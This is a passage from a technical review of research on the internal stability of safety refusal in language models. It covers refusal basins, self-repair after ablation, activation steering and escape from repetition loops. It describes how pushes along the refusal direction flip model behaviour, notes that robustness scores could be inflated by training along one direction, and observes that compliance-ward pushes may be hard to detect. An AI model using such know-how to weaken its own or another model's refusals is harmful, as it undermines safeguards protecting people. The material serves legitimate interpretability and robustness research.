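The group then injected synthetic states into Llama at various depths and ran the remaining layers. The more layers a state had passed through, the closer its growth came to the natural rate. States in random directions first grew a great deal, then very little, and then approached the natural rate. New circles drawn at each layer from 13 to 28 were consistent with this. In the plotted example, a random-direction state entered a region of low growth almost at once, and a shuffled state eventually reached the small local peak of growth where natural states tend to be.

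This experiment is the paper's best evidence of attraction because it follows synthetic states over many layers, and passing through more layers brought them closer to natural states. But a synthetic state has no undisturbed version to return to, so the experiment shows movement toward natural states in general, not recovery of a particular one. The same process might turn a disturbed refusing state into a natural state that complies.

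### Two basins along the refusal direction

The researchers studied refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction in the usual way from harmful and harmless requests, at the token that ends the user's message. They then drew a map for each token of a reply, with the refusal direction on the vertical axis and a random direction on the horizontal axis.

For the benign request, "Why is the sky blue?", the hidden state lay in a basin at each token of the answer, and many of the maps had a second, shallow basin further along the refusal direction. The harmful request asked how to poison someone, and the model refused. Many of the maps for this refusal also had two basins, but the refusal states lay in a deep one and the shallow one was on the compliance side.

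The researchers then repeated the question about the sky and moved one hidden state, at the first token of the reply, along the refusal direction to the point of lowest speed in the refusal basin. The model refused to answer. At later tokens, where the researchers changed nothing, most maps had several basins, and the states tended to lie in the one on the refusal side. Arditi and colleagues had induced refusals by pushing at every token. This experiment used a stronger push, but at only one token.

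The maps support the view that refusal and compliance are distinct states with an unstable region between them, as in the toy model with two hollows. The deeper basin was always the one the reply already occupied, so the maps give no sign that refusal is inherently more stable. The difference in depth may be partly an effect of the probe. Each map is a slice through the current hidden state that varies one direction and keeps everything else about the state fixed. The slice passes through the middle of the occupied basin but may cut only the edge of the other, which would make the other look shallow.

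The refusal maps are illustrations, though, and much weaker evidence than the comparisons of natural and synthetic states. They come from one model and two requests. The paper doesn't report how many maps had two basins, or how often such a push produces a refusal over a larger set of questions. It also doesn't include a control with an equally large push in a random direction. The push moved a complying state toward refusal, and the paper doesn't report how far a refusing state would have to be pushed to cross the barrier. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or a criticism of the results.

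### Whether the first word is enough

The later tokens could have ended up in the refusal basin for two reasons. The altered hidden state may have affected them directly through attention. Or the push may have changed the first word of the reply, and the model then continued a text that already began like a refusal.

An experiment on a different kind of refusal helps distinguish these explanations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied questions that a model declines because it lacks the answer, such as questions about events after its training data ends. For 30 such questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly, Kazei pushed the hidden state once, at the last token of the prompt. With a push 0.9 times as long as the state, 97% of the replies opened with the wording of a refusal, typically "As of", but only 30% went on to refuse. Most of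 the others gave an answer after the cautious opening. Doubling the push raised the share of refusal openings to 100% but left full refusals at 30%.

Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing any hidden state, also led to a refusal in about a third of cases. This match is not very surprising, because Kazei made the push after Qwen's last layer, where it could influence the rest of the reply only through the token it selected. Still, the result shows that an opening can be enough to cause a refusal, though often it isn't.

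In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei pushed at layer 19, which left several layers to process the change. A push about 0.3 times the length of the hidden state turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 7% for random directions. The rate rose to 40% at 0.9 times the length and reached 87% only with pushes far longer than the hidden state. A single push can induce refusal in other models too, but much less reliably than the one example from Llama might suggest.

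How far this carries over depends on whether knowledge refusals and safety refusals share a mechanism. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared them using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Finlayson's group used, the directions for the two kinds had a cosine of 0.794 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 85% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 59% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two kinds differed most in the upper layers, and Kazei intervened at the end of the network in Qwen, so the comparison with safety refusal is useful but loose.

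One could run the missing control for Llama simply by giving the model the first token of the induced refusal as text, leaving the hidden states alone and drawing the same maps. If the later states fell into the refusal basin just as often, the text already written would explain which basin they occupy at each token.

### A quantitative test with languages

To test whether basins help to predict behaviour, Finlayson and colleagues switched from refusal to languages, because a single token usually shows which language the output is in. They averaged the hidden states of English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, then subtracted the English average from the other two to get directions from English toward Chinese and Greek. Maps along these directions had three basins, and the states from each language lay in their own basin. The English basin was by far the largest,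 and the other two divided the remaining space between them.

They also moved along the circle from English toward Chinese and recorded the model's most likely next token at each angle. States in one basin led to English tokens and states in the other to Chinese ones. This sweep links the basins to what the model writes, but they did not do one for the refusal maps.

The group then used the basins to choose how far to move each state. The usual method adds the same vector to every state, which may move some too far and others not far enough. The basin-aware method moves each state to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. It leaves the state alone if the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, as often happens when the text is already Chinese. The researchers tested both methods on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. For comparison,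 they also searched for the strength that worked best on each token, which sets an upper limit for any such method.

| How the strength was chosen | Non-Chinese next token, Wikipedia / other web | Chinese next token, Wikipedia / other web |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 17.2% / 18.7% | 59.2% / 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 11.2% / 8.2% | 68.1% / 74.8% |
| Basin-aware | 10.6% / 6.6% | 69.1% / 77.9% |
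| Best strength for each token | 4.4% / 3.9% | 79.1% / 82.4% |

(The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither group.)

The basin-aware method beat the best fixed strength on every measure, by modest but statistically significant margins. The paper's headline figures, 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones, come from web pages outside Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the changes were about 6% and 1.5%. On the other pages, the method closed 37% of the gap in non-Chinese tokens between the best fixed strength and the upper limit, compared with only 9% on Wikipedia. The researchers had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, so the larger gain elsewhere suggests that the basin-aware method transfers better to unfamiliar text.

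The comparison changes two things at once, because the basin-aware method both aims at a basin and gives each token its own strength. Aparin and Gaintseva point out that adding a fixed vector turns different states by different amounts, depending on their length and original direction. Part of the gain may therefore come from adjusting the strength for each token rather than from aiming at the basin. A stronger control would turn every state to the same angle with the target language and test whether aiming at the basin still does better. Even so, the method found good strengths without using the model's predicted tokens, which would be hard to explain if the basins were irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

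### Whether the basins attract

A basin on these maps is a region where the layers stretch the distances between states less than they do nearby, so neighbouring states may still move apart inside it, as they may on a plateau. The authors describe their basins as "attracting", but a low point in speed does not by itself show that they are.

The probe could settle part of the question with data it already produces. When the input turns by a small angle, the output turns by at most

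‖η̇(θ)‖ / ‖η(θ)‖

times that angle. If this ratio is below 1 at a refusing state, the block really does shrink small changes of direction along the circle, even though the hidden state is getting longer. If the ratio is above 1, the test is inconclusive, because some of the speed may go into changing the output's length. For larger disturbances, an experimenter would still have to displace a refusing state and check whether it returns.

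Other work gives reason to doubt that ordinary transformers contain many attractors in the strict sense. Mudarisov and colleagues searched two GPT-2 and two Pythia models for hidden states whose direction a layer would leave unchanged, the nearest equivalent of a fixed point. Of 140 approximate candidates, 8 attracted nearby states from all sides, 16 repelled them, and 116 were saddles, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others. The researchers conclude that hidden states mostly pass through such regions instead of settling in them.

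These candidates were not exact fixed points, and finding them required a simplified version of attention in which a token interacts only with others like itself. A saddle is also compatible with a refusal basin over a limited number of layers, because one expanding direction among thousands is enough to make a point a saddle. The layers could hold a state in place along the refusal direction while it drifts along directions related to the topic or the next word.

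Researchers have also only partly settled which components keep the state in its basin. Nishikawa and colleagues interpret their experiments as showing that attention selects a basin by bringing in context and the MLPs then stabilise the state inside it. Finlayson's group removed the preceding text in some experiments to isolate the MLPs. Those experiments measured how the layers treat a state that is already in a basin. They provide little evidence about how a harmful request reaches the refusal basin, which requires attention to carry the request's content to the start of the reply.

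### Turning basin shape into a robustness score

If further work confirms the basins, their shape could give a measure of how robust refusal is. The paper does not propose one, but its curves contain two natural ingredients. Width is the angle from a refusing state to the barrier on the side of compliance. Depth is the logarithm of the ratio between the speed at the barrier and the speed at the bottom of the basin:

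D = ln(speed at barrier / speed at bottom)

In the toy model, the refusal basin's depth is roughly 10.2 over 32 layers and half that over 16. The distance from refusal to the ridge is 1 in both cases, so a push of 1.1 leads to compliance however deep the basin is. Width therefore determines how large a push has to be to cause compliance, while depth indicates how thoroughly small pushes fade and how sharp the boundary is. A robustness score should start from width and report depth separately.

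*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a similar measure for a safety filter that detects malicious instructions hidden in documents. The filter measures a hidden state's component along a chosen direction and raises an alarm above a threshold. Its "latent robustness radius" is the size of the smallest change to a harmless input's hidden state that would trigger the alarm. The radius is b − S(x), where b is the threshold and S(x) is the measured component. This formula is exact because the filter's boundary is flat and its designers know where it is. The boundary between refusing and complying in a chat model is probably curved, and researchers would have to find it by experiment.

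They could not rely on speed alone to find it. Panahi and colleagues proved that layers can stretch strongly in places where the decision doesn't change, so they would need to check each barrier against the model's replies, as in the language experiment. The score would also have to cover many harmful requests. A value that 95% of the requests exceed would be more informative than an average, which could look reassuring even if a few requests sat next to the boundary.

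The direction of measurement is the harder problem. A basin's width along the refusal direction sets only an upper limit on the smallest push that would move the model out of it, because there may be a shorter way out in another direction. Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that control safety refusal about equally well, and the basin may be narrower along one of the others. A developer who trained a model to widen the basin along one direction could therefore raise the score without making refusal any harder to disrupt.

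## Self-repair after part of the network is removed

Low stretching inside a basin suggests that small disturbances fade. A more direct test is to remove part of the network and see whether the rest compensates. Researchers have done this since at least 2022, usually to learn what a component does. They expect the removal, called ablation, to worsen the output in proportion to the component's importance. Often the output worsens less than that, because later components change in ways that offset part of the loss. This self-repair looks like what a stable state would produce.

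Ablating a component that adds a vector c to the residual stream pushes the hidden state by −c, and the later layers then run as usual. The experimenter chooses the component, and the component's output determines the direction and size of the push. Self-repair in this sense happens within one pass through the layers, unlike the corrections a model may write partway through a reply.

### The Hydra effect

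In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts to complete, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers run.

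In most layers, the total effect was the smaller of the two measures. The two would have agreed if later layers had not responded to the change, and the total effect should have been larger if later layers had depended on the missing output. The researchers found two reasons in the later layers. First, another attention layer could compensate. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Second, some late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was removed.

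A small model in the paper separates the two. Let the prompt supply a number u, let an early layer pass it on as x = u, and let a later layer add f:

y = x + f

- In the erasure network, f = −x, so y is always 0.
- In the repair network, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u.

Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both networks. The repair network replaces what was removed, but the erasure network had no output to preserve.

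Chinchilla showed both responses. At middle layers, they together restored about 70% of the lost score. They were most predictable after ablations at layer 23 of 32, where they explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' direct effects. Almost all of the response to those ablations came from MLPs that had been lowering the score, so the self-repair was mainly a reduction in erasure.

Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation for self-repair because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components and so favour networks that tolerate the loss.

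### Partial, noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from whole layers and factual prompts to single attention heads and general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

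Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original effect, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. A basin should give more regular results, at least for pushes that leave the state well inside its boundary.

Part of the repair came from the final normalization, which divides the hidden state by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. When no later component responds, the change in score is

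Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect

Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. That looks like 38% repair, although no later attention head or MLP has compensated for the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head mattered most, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of its direct effect, and they treat the number as a rough guide. Rescaling could not restore a refusal, because it multiplies the scores of refusing and complying words by the same factor and doesn't change which is higher after the damage.

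Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons that had opposed the head's output and did so less after the ablation. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons compensated varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens.

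Rushing and Nanda also consider an explanation that would make some self-repair genuine. In this explanation, an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do the task also cancels the signal. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal stays in the stream and a later head does the task instead. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads began to copy names when the researchers gave them the hidden state that the earlier name-copying heads normally read. However, the explanation does not seem to be general, since heads for basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, did not appear to have replacements.

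### Deleting and swapping whole layers

A much cruder test is to skip a whole layer. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Intervening on the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models.

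Middle layers' tolerance of deletion would be expected with or without a basin. In the toy model, every layer adds zero to a state resting at +1, so deleting one leaves the state unchanged. Even without a basin, the residual connection carries the stream past a missing layer, so deleting a layer that would have added little leaves the stream nearly intact. Lad and colleagues name both redundancy and self-repair as possible causes.

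The result for the first layer seems to conflict with the prediction that recovery grows with the number of layers left. This is probably because no later layer can do what the first layer does. The researchers regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so without it the rest of the network lacks usable information about the current token. Later layers can correct an error only if the information they need is still in the stream.

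To show recovery, an experimenter would have to delete a layer and measure the distance between the damaged and intact networks' hidden states at each later layer. A shrinking distance would be evidence of repair. The final prediction can stay the same even if the distance never shrinks, so checking the prediction alone is not enough.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Components also oppose each other in an undamaged network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026; first presented at NeurIPS 2025) examines what each layer adds to the stream. If layers build on each other, the cosine similarity between one layer's addition and the next layer's should be zero or positive. The paper averages this similarity over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in several languages and with some code.

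In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers was negative through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. It averaged about −0.2, with the lowest values about −0.4. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. If two outputs are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first and is mostly at right angles to it.

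The effect is too large to be chance. When the researchers paired one layer's addition on one token with the next layer's addition on a different token, the cosine averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Training creates the effect. A checkpoint of OLMo 7B at 5% of training did not show it consistently, but one at 21% had begun to. Most of the opposition comes from the MLPs. This agrees with the plateau experiment in GPT-2 Large, where freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus.

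But the GPT-2 and Phi families have plateaus without this pattern, so systematic opposition between neighbouring layers is not necessary for plateaus, although it may contribute to them in other models.

To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a by factors between 0 and 2 before passing it on. The second layer's opposition to a grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed a completely, the second layer's output turned positive along the missing direction, most clearly in early layers, replacing a little of what they had removed. The response must therefore cross zero at a factor between 0 and 1. If a layer restored the original state, its response would cross zero at exactly 1, but these layers were still removing some of a at that factor.

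The researchers then used the Jacobian to find which parts of *a* the second layer opposes. They averaged the matrix f′, the Jacobian without its identity term, with its transpose. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer writes back an equal and opposite amount along that direction, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 means it adds half as much again. The values for the strongest parts of *a* clustered near −1 and near 0.5 where neighbouring layers opposed each other, and near zero where they did not. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B were negative.

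That sounds like strong evidence of contraction, but averaging with the transpose discards anything a layer writes at right angles to the push. Consider a layer with

f′ = [ −0.5  −3 ]
   [  3  −0.5 ]

Both eigenvalues of the averaged matrix are −0.5, so every direction counts as corrected. But a push of (1, 0) comes out of the layer as (0.5, 3), about three times as long. Mostly negative eigenvalues are therefore compatible with Farid's finding that single layers in trained Pythia models are strongly expansive.

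Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, using more context, removes the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would keep only the right one. They did not test this directly, but opposition is more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the layers, while the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6.

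Line breaks and the word "assistant" were among the most corrected tokens. Chat templates put these tokens just before the reply, where researchers usually read the refusal direction, so this correction may be common at the positions that matter most for refusal.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that much of what earlier studies called self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, the components that appear to compensate were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, and they continue to do so when the signal changes.

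Four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, had to label statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The verdict margin is the average score of the right answer's tokens minus the average score of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of this margin.

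An ablation is one value on a continuous scale. Let a be the core's activation on a statement and m the average of a and its activation on the partner. The researchers set the core to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − m)

and call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the core is as usual, at 0 it carries no information about which statement it has read, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner.

Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m = 3. Setting the neuron to zero then distorts the signal instead of removing it. On the true statement, zero corresponds to λ = −1.5, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement, it corresponds to λ = +1.5, which makes the signal 50% stronger. Replacing the activation with an average over many prompts is neutral on average but not for each pair. In GPT-2 Small, that method put λ outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the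 pairs at one attention head and only 8% at another. The same ablation therefore changes the signal by different amounts on different prompts, which may have caused some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues next chose a set of directions using only the weights. Most were single neurons and channels of attention heads that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "fake". The core could influence 81 of these directions. They measured the contribution of a direction r at a given dose by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement at the corresponding dose and recording how much the verdict margin fell. Contributions are positive for directions that support the right answer and negative for those that oppose it.

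Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions followed an approximately straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that does not depend on the core, and the slope γ_r is the part that does. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, which work against the core's signal, and those with a positive slope are relays, which pass it on. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. This ratio applies only to this set, which the researchers selected for its vocabulary.

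The researchers chose the 68 directions by their slope, regardless of how well a line fitted. The evidence for straightness comes from doses of ±½, which they ran after fixing the lines. The lines' predictions were off by a median of 9% of each direction's range. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave smaller errors, so the true curves bend slightly. The law no longer holds beyond full reversal, where the curves flatten out.

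One neuron in the last layers of Qwen shows what an ablation study would make of this. Its own part is −1.79 and its slope −1.16, so the law gives these contributions to the verdict margin:

| Dose of the core | Contribution of the Qwen neuron |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −2.95 |
| 0 (no signal) | −1.79 |
| −1 (reversed) | −0.63 |

After the core's signal is removed, the neuron still lowers the margin by 1.79 points. The apparent repair of 1.16 points occurs because the neuron lowers the margin less than it did before.

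Counterweights can also help preserve the right answer. In Gemma, the strongest counterweight neuron opposed the right answer in the intact model and supported it when the core was fully reversed, as expected if the neuron opposes the core's signal in proportion to its strength. Blocking the neuron's contribution during full reversal reduced Gemma's remaining margin on true statements by 31%. Blocking the equivalent neuron in Llama reduced the margin by 1.7%.

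Further results suggest that the slopes are a property of the network, not a product of the intervention. Using only the weights, the researchers compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each component reads. Slopes tended to be steeper where the match was better, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The main counterweights also responded the same way in the base models, before any chat training. Developers who train a model to refuse therefore start from a network that already contains this opposition, at least for factual verdicts.

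The law also held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the GPT-2 Small circuit where researchers first reported backups. This circuit completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. All seven heads had negative slopes, and earlier researchers had labelled five of them as backups. A head already known to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict had by far the steepest slope.

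Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for one featured direction in each of three models. This is compatible with the 30% reported by Rushing and Nanda, because deleting an output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping in a value from the partner statement does not necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that their limit does not apply to deletion.

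### Self-repair without a basin

A counterweight can make a network look as if it has repaired itself. Suppose a core contributes 4 to the refusal score and a counterweight contributes −1, for a total of 3. An experimenter who removes the core's signal expects the score to drop by 4. But the counterweight's contribution disappears too, so the score drops by only 3, to 0. The calculation gives 25% self-repair, although nothing has switched on to compensate and none of the refusal score remains. In a network with a core of 3 and no counterweight, the score would also fall from 3 to 0, but the calculation would give no self-repair.

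Even with a high repair rate, the total could fall to zero. If the core contributed 10 and later components −7, and removing the core also eliminated the −7, the total would drop from 3 to zero. An ablation study would still count this as 70% repair, the same share as in Chinchilla.

The contrast with a basin is clearer at intermediate doses. In the example, the core contributes 4λ and the counterweight contributes −λ, for a total of 3λ. The table compares this with the toy model.

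| Signal left after the disturbance | Output with a counterweight, as a share of normal | Toy model's refusal state after 32 layers, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| −10% | −10% | −92% |

With the counterweight, the output falls steadily as the signal falls, so there is no plateau, threshold or return like those in the toy model.

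A negative slope is also consistent with a basin. The core contributes 4λ, so the later components would have to contribute 3 − 4λ to hold the total at 3 at every dose. Like the counterweight's contribution, this is a straight line with a negative slope and equals −1 in the intact network. The two differ only when the core's signal changes. At λ = 0, the contribution needed for a basin is 3, while the counterweight's is 0.

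Real components can fall between a counterweight and a backup. One direction in Mistral has an own part of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it adds 0.22 to the verdict in the intact model and 0.30 once the core's signal is gone. Its negative slope makes it a counterweight, but it behaves like a modest backup. Stability therefore depends on whether the whole network's output holds steady as the dose changes.

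The true/false experiments showed no plateau. Fully reversing the core removed more than half of the total effect in every model. The researchers also continued to more extreme doses in equal steps. On true statements in Llama, the first four steps removed 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7 points of margin, whereas a plateau would have made the first loss much smaller than the second. On false statements in Qwen, the first step removed 4.7 points and the second 7.5. This loss accelerates, as it should near a boundary, but the first step already removed 40% of the margin. All the models still gave the right answer after one step because their margins were larger than the loss.

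These results don't rule out basins elsewhere. The experiments changed only one or two neurons and measured a single answer token, and a state may have a flat region in most directions but not along the one that encodes the verdict. Finlayson and colleagues saw synthetic hidden states drift toward natural ones over many layers, which proportional opposition to a single core would not explain. But self-repair alone is weak evidence for a basin, because the opposition is present before any damage and need not restore the original state.

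### Late correction, and the missing test for refusal

Late layers sometimes reverse the apparent answer in the middle layers. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied pairs of short texts that differ in a single detail, such as a negation, which changes the right answer. Some of the pairs concern harm, deception or security. Deng converted the hidden state at each layer into scores for the two answers. In many models, the wrong answer scored higher somewhere in the middle layers, and the right one scored higher near the end. When Deng moved a middle-layer state into a neutral prompt, it made the model produce the wrong word, which suggests that the reversal was not just an artefact of reading hidden states too early.

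Deng then weakened the last 15% of the layers. Removing their contributions entirely lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs only from 98% to 95%. But 11% of the answers flipped in the third of pairs that had leaned furthest the wrong way, compared with none in the third that had leaned least. On a second task, about who did what to whom, the rates were 29.3% and 3.4%. Average accuracy can thus stay high even when some answers depend on a few late layers.

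This correction happens in the undamaged model, so it is not recovery from a push. Because a state's basin depends only on the final output, the middle-layer states were already in the basin of the right answer when their scores favoured the wrong one. The middle-layer scores for a harmful request could likewise favour compliance even if the model ends up refusing. They could also favour refusal even if it ends up complying, which is another reason to test recovery at the output.

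Deng measured whether answers were correct, and McGrath and colleagues measured factual recall. Rushing and Nanda mainly measured next-token prediction, as did Lad and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues measured true/false verdicts and name completion. None of them measured whether refusal repairs itself. The nearest result is Kompella and Mahajan's single push in Sarvam-30B, which tested compliance instead of refusal. They used only one push size, so their result can't show whether the later layers' cancellation was proportional or had a threshold.

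The dose method could settle this for refusal. An experimenter would take harmful requests that a model refuses, weaken the internal signal for refusal at one layer by 10%, 20% and so on, and record the final refusal score and the contributions of the later components each time. If the score fell in proportion to the signal, counterweights would be enough to explain any apparent repair. If the score stayed level for the first several reductions and then dropped sharply, while the hidden state moved back toward its undisturbed path, refusal would have the same kind of stability as the toy model.

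## Recovery and escape while the model is writing

In a single pass through Llama 3 8B, a disturbed hidden state has at most 32 layers in which to recover. A reply can run to hundreds of tokens, and each token takes another full pass, which gives the model much more time to return to a refusal. But each token also becomes input for every later one, so a wrong word can keep affecting the reply after the disturbance that caused it has ended.

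While the model is writing, the state is the whole text so far. The text only grows, so the model never strictly returns to an earlier state, as Farid points out. Claims about stable states can therefore only concern the most recent stretch of text. Recovery here means that the model resumes the kind of reply it would have written without the disturbance.

### Returning to the topic under a constant push

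The clearest experiment on this kind of recovery concerns the topic of a reply, not refusal. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) put 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, to five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They added an unrelated concept to the model's residual stream at one layer for every token it generated. They took the concepts from sparse autoencoder dictionaries and left out any that the question itself would activate.

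They set the strength of each push so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Without a push, answers scored about 90. Another language model split each reply into attempts wherever the original model openly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its 4,877 replies. In 3.8% of all replies, it did so and its last attempt scored higher than its first. The four smaller models improved this way in less than 1% of replies. The push caused the restarts, since none of the 7,892 replies without a push contained one. Directions made from Wikipedia articles instead of dictionary entries gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

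In one case, the model was asked about probability and pushed toward human body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, but the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law, which is from optics. The toy model behaves roughly the same way under a weak repeated push, which shifts a resting state without destroying it.

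Restarts were most common when the push was slightly weaker than the calibrated strength. Much weaker pushes left little to correct, and much stronger ones made the text repetitive. The counts also miss cases where the text returns to the topic without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect these silent recoveries, but it rated them far higher than a human did, so they did not rely on it. The gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models is therefore in explicit recovery, and the smaller models may recover silently.

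### Correcting the text and resisting the push

A model could restart its answer because its hidden states reveal the push, or because it reads its own irrelevant text. To test whether the text alone is enough, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of replies that had gone off topic as the start of its own reply, with the push switched off. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With the push on, it restarted in 2 to 3% of cases on the same questions, and only about half of those restarts improved the answer. Irrelevant text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the push makes restarts less frequent and less likely to improve the answer.

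A second control asked what keeps the model on topic afterwards, while the push continues. The researchers used 447 successful recoveries and scored only the later text:

- With no earlier text to build on, the pushed model scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage as long as the model's own correction, it scored 30.4.
- The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5.

On-topic text thus accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from resistance inside the network, or from corrective wording being a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text. The comparison is also biased in favour of resistance, because the 447 episodes were included for having ended in improvement, while the continuations of the on-topic passages were not selected by outcome. Sampling fresh continuations from just after each correction would remove this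 bias and might shrink the gap.

Some evidence suggests that particular internal components contribute to restarts. Switching off 26 dictionary entries that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic replies cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off comparable random entries did not reduce them. But the entries more active on on-topic text mattered about as much as those more active on off-topic text, so the 26 do not simply detect off-topic text.

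Prompting or training can also make a model restart more often without making each restart more likely to help. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose to 31.7%, but about the same share of them succeeded. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. Similarly, a model trained to write "I should not continue" halfway through a harmful answer might learn the phrase but continue anyway.

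None of these pushes targeted refusal, and the researchers' choice of concepts made it unlikely that any would. They kept concrete concepts, such as Hawaiian tourism, and filtered out abstract ones, such as "The assistant should reject the user's request diplomatically". They report that models struggle to recognise steering by abstract concepts as abnormal. A push toward compliance might also be harder to notice in the text, because a harmful answer to a harmful request is still on topic.

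### Escape from a repetition loop

Even without a push, generation is noisy because a model usually picks each token at random, according to its probability. The temperature, T, controls how random this choice is. A token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), so raising T brings the probabilities closer together. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

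Physicists have a theory of how noise dislodges a system from a stable state. A particle in a well, kicked at random, eventually gets over the edge, and the average time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. Farid showed that language models escape from repetition loops by nearly the same law. Small models decoding greedily often get stuck on one sentence and repeat it until they run out of space. At each step in such a loop, the next token of the loop has the highest score. Let Δ_y be its lead over a rival token y. The chance of leaving the loop at that step is

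S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of e^(−Δ_y/T) over all rivals

At low temperature T, the closest rival tokens dominate the sum, so the chance of sampling a rival is about m e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest logit gap between the leading token and a rival, and m is the number of rivals at that gap. In the analogy with a particle escaping over a barrier, the logit gap corresponds to the barrier height and the temperature to the noise. Unlike the particle, which needs many small kicks to climb the barrier, a language model can leave refusal by sampling a single token.

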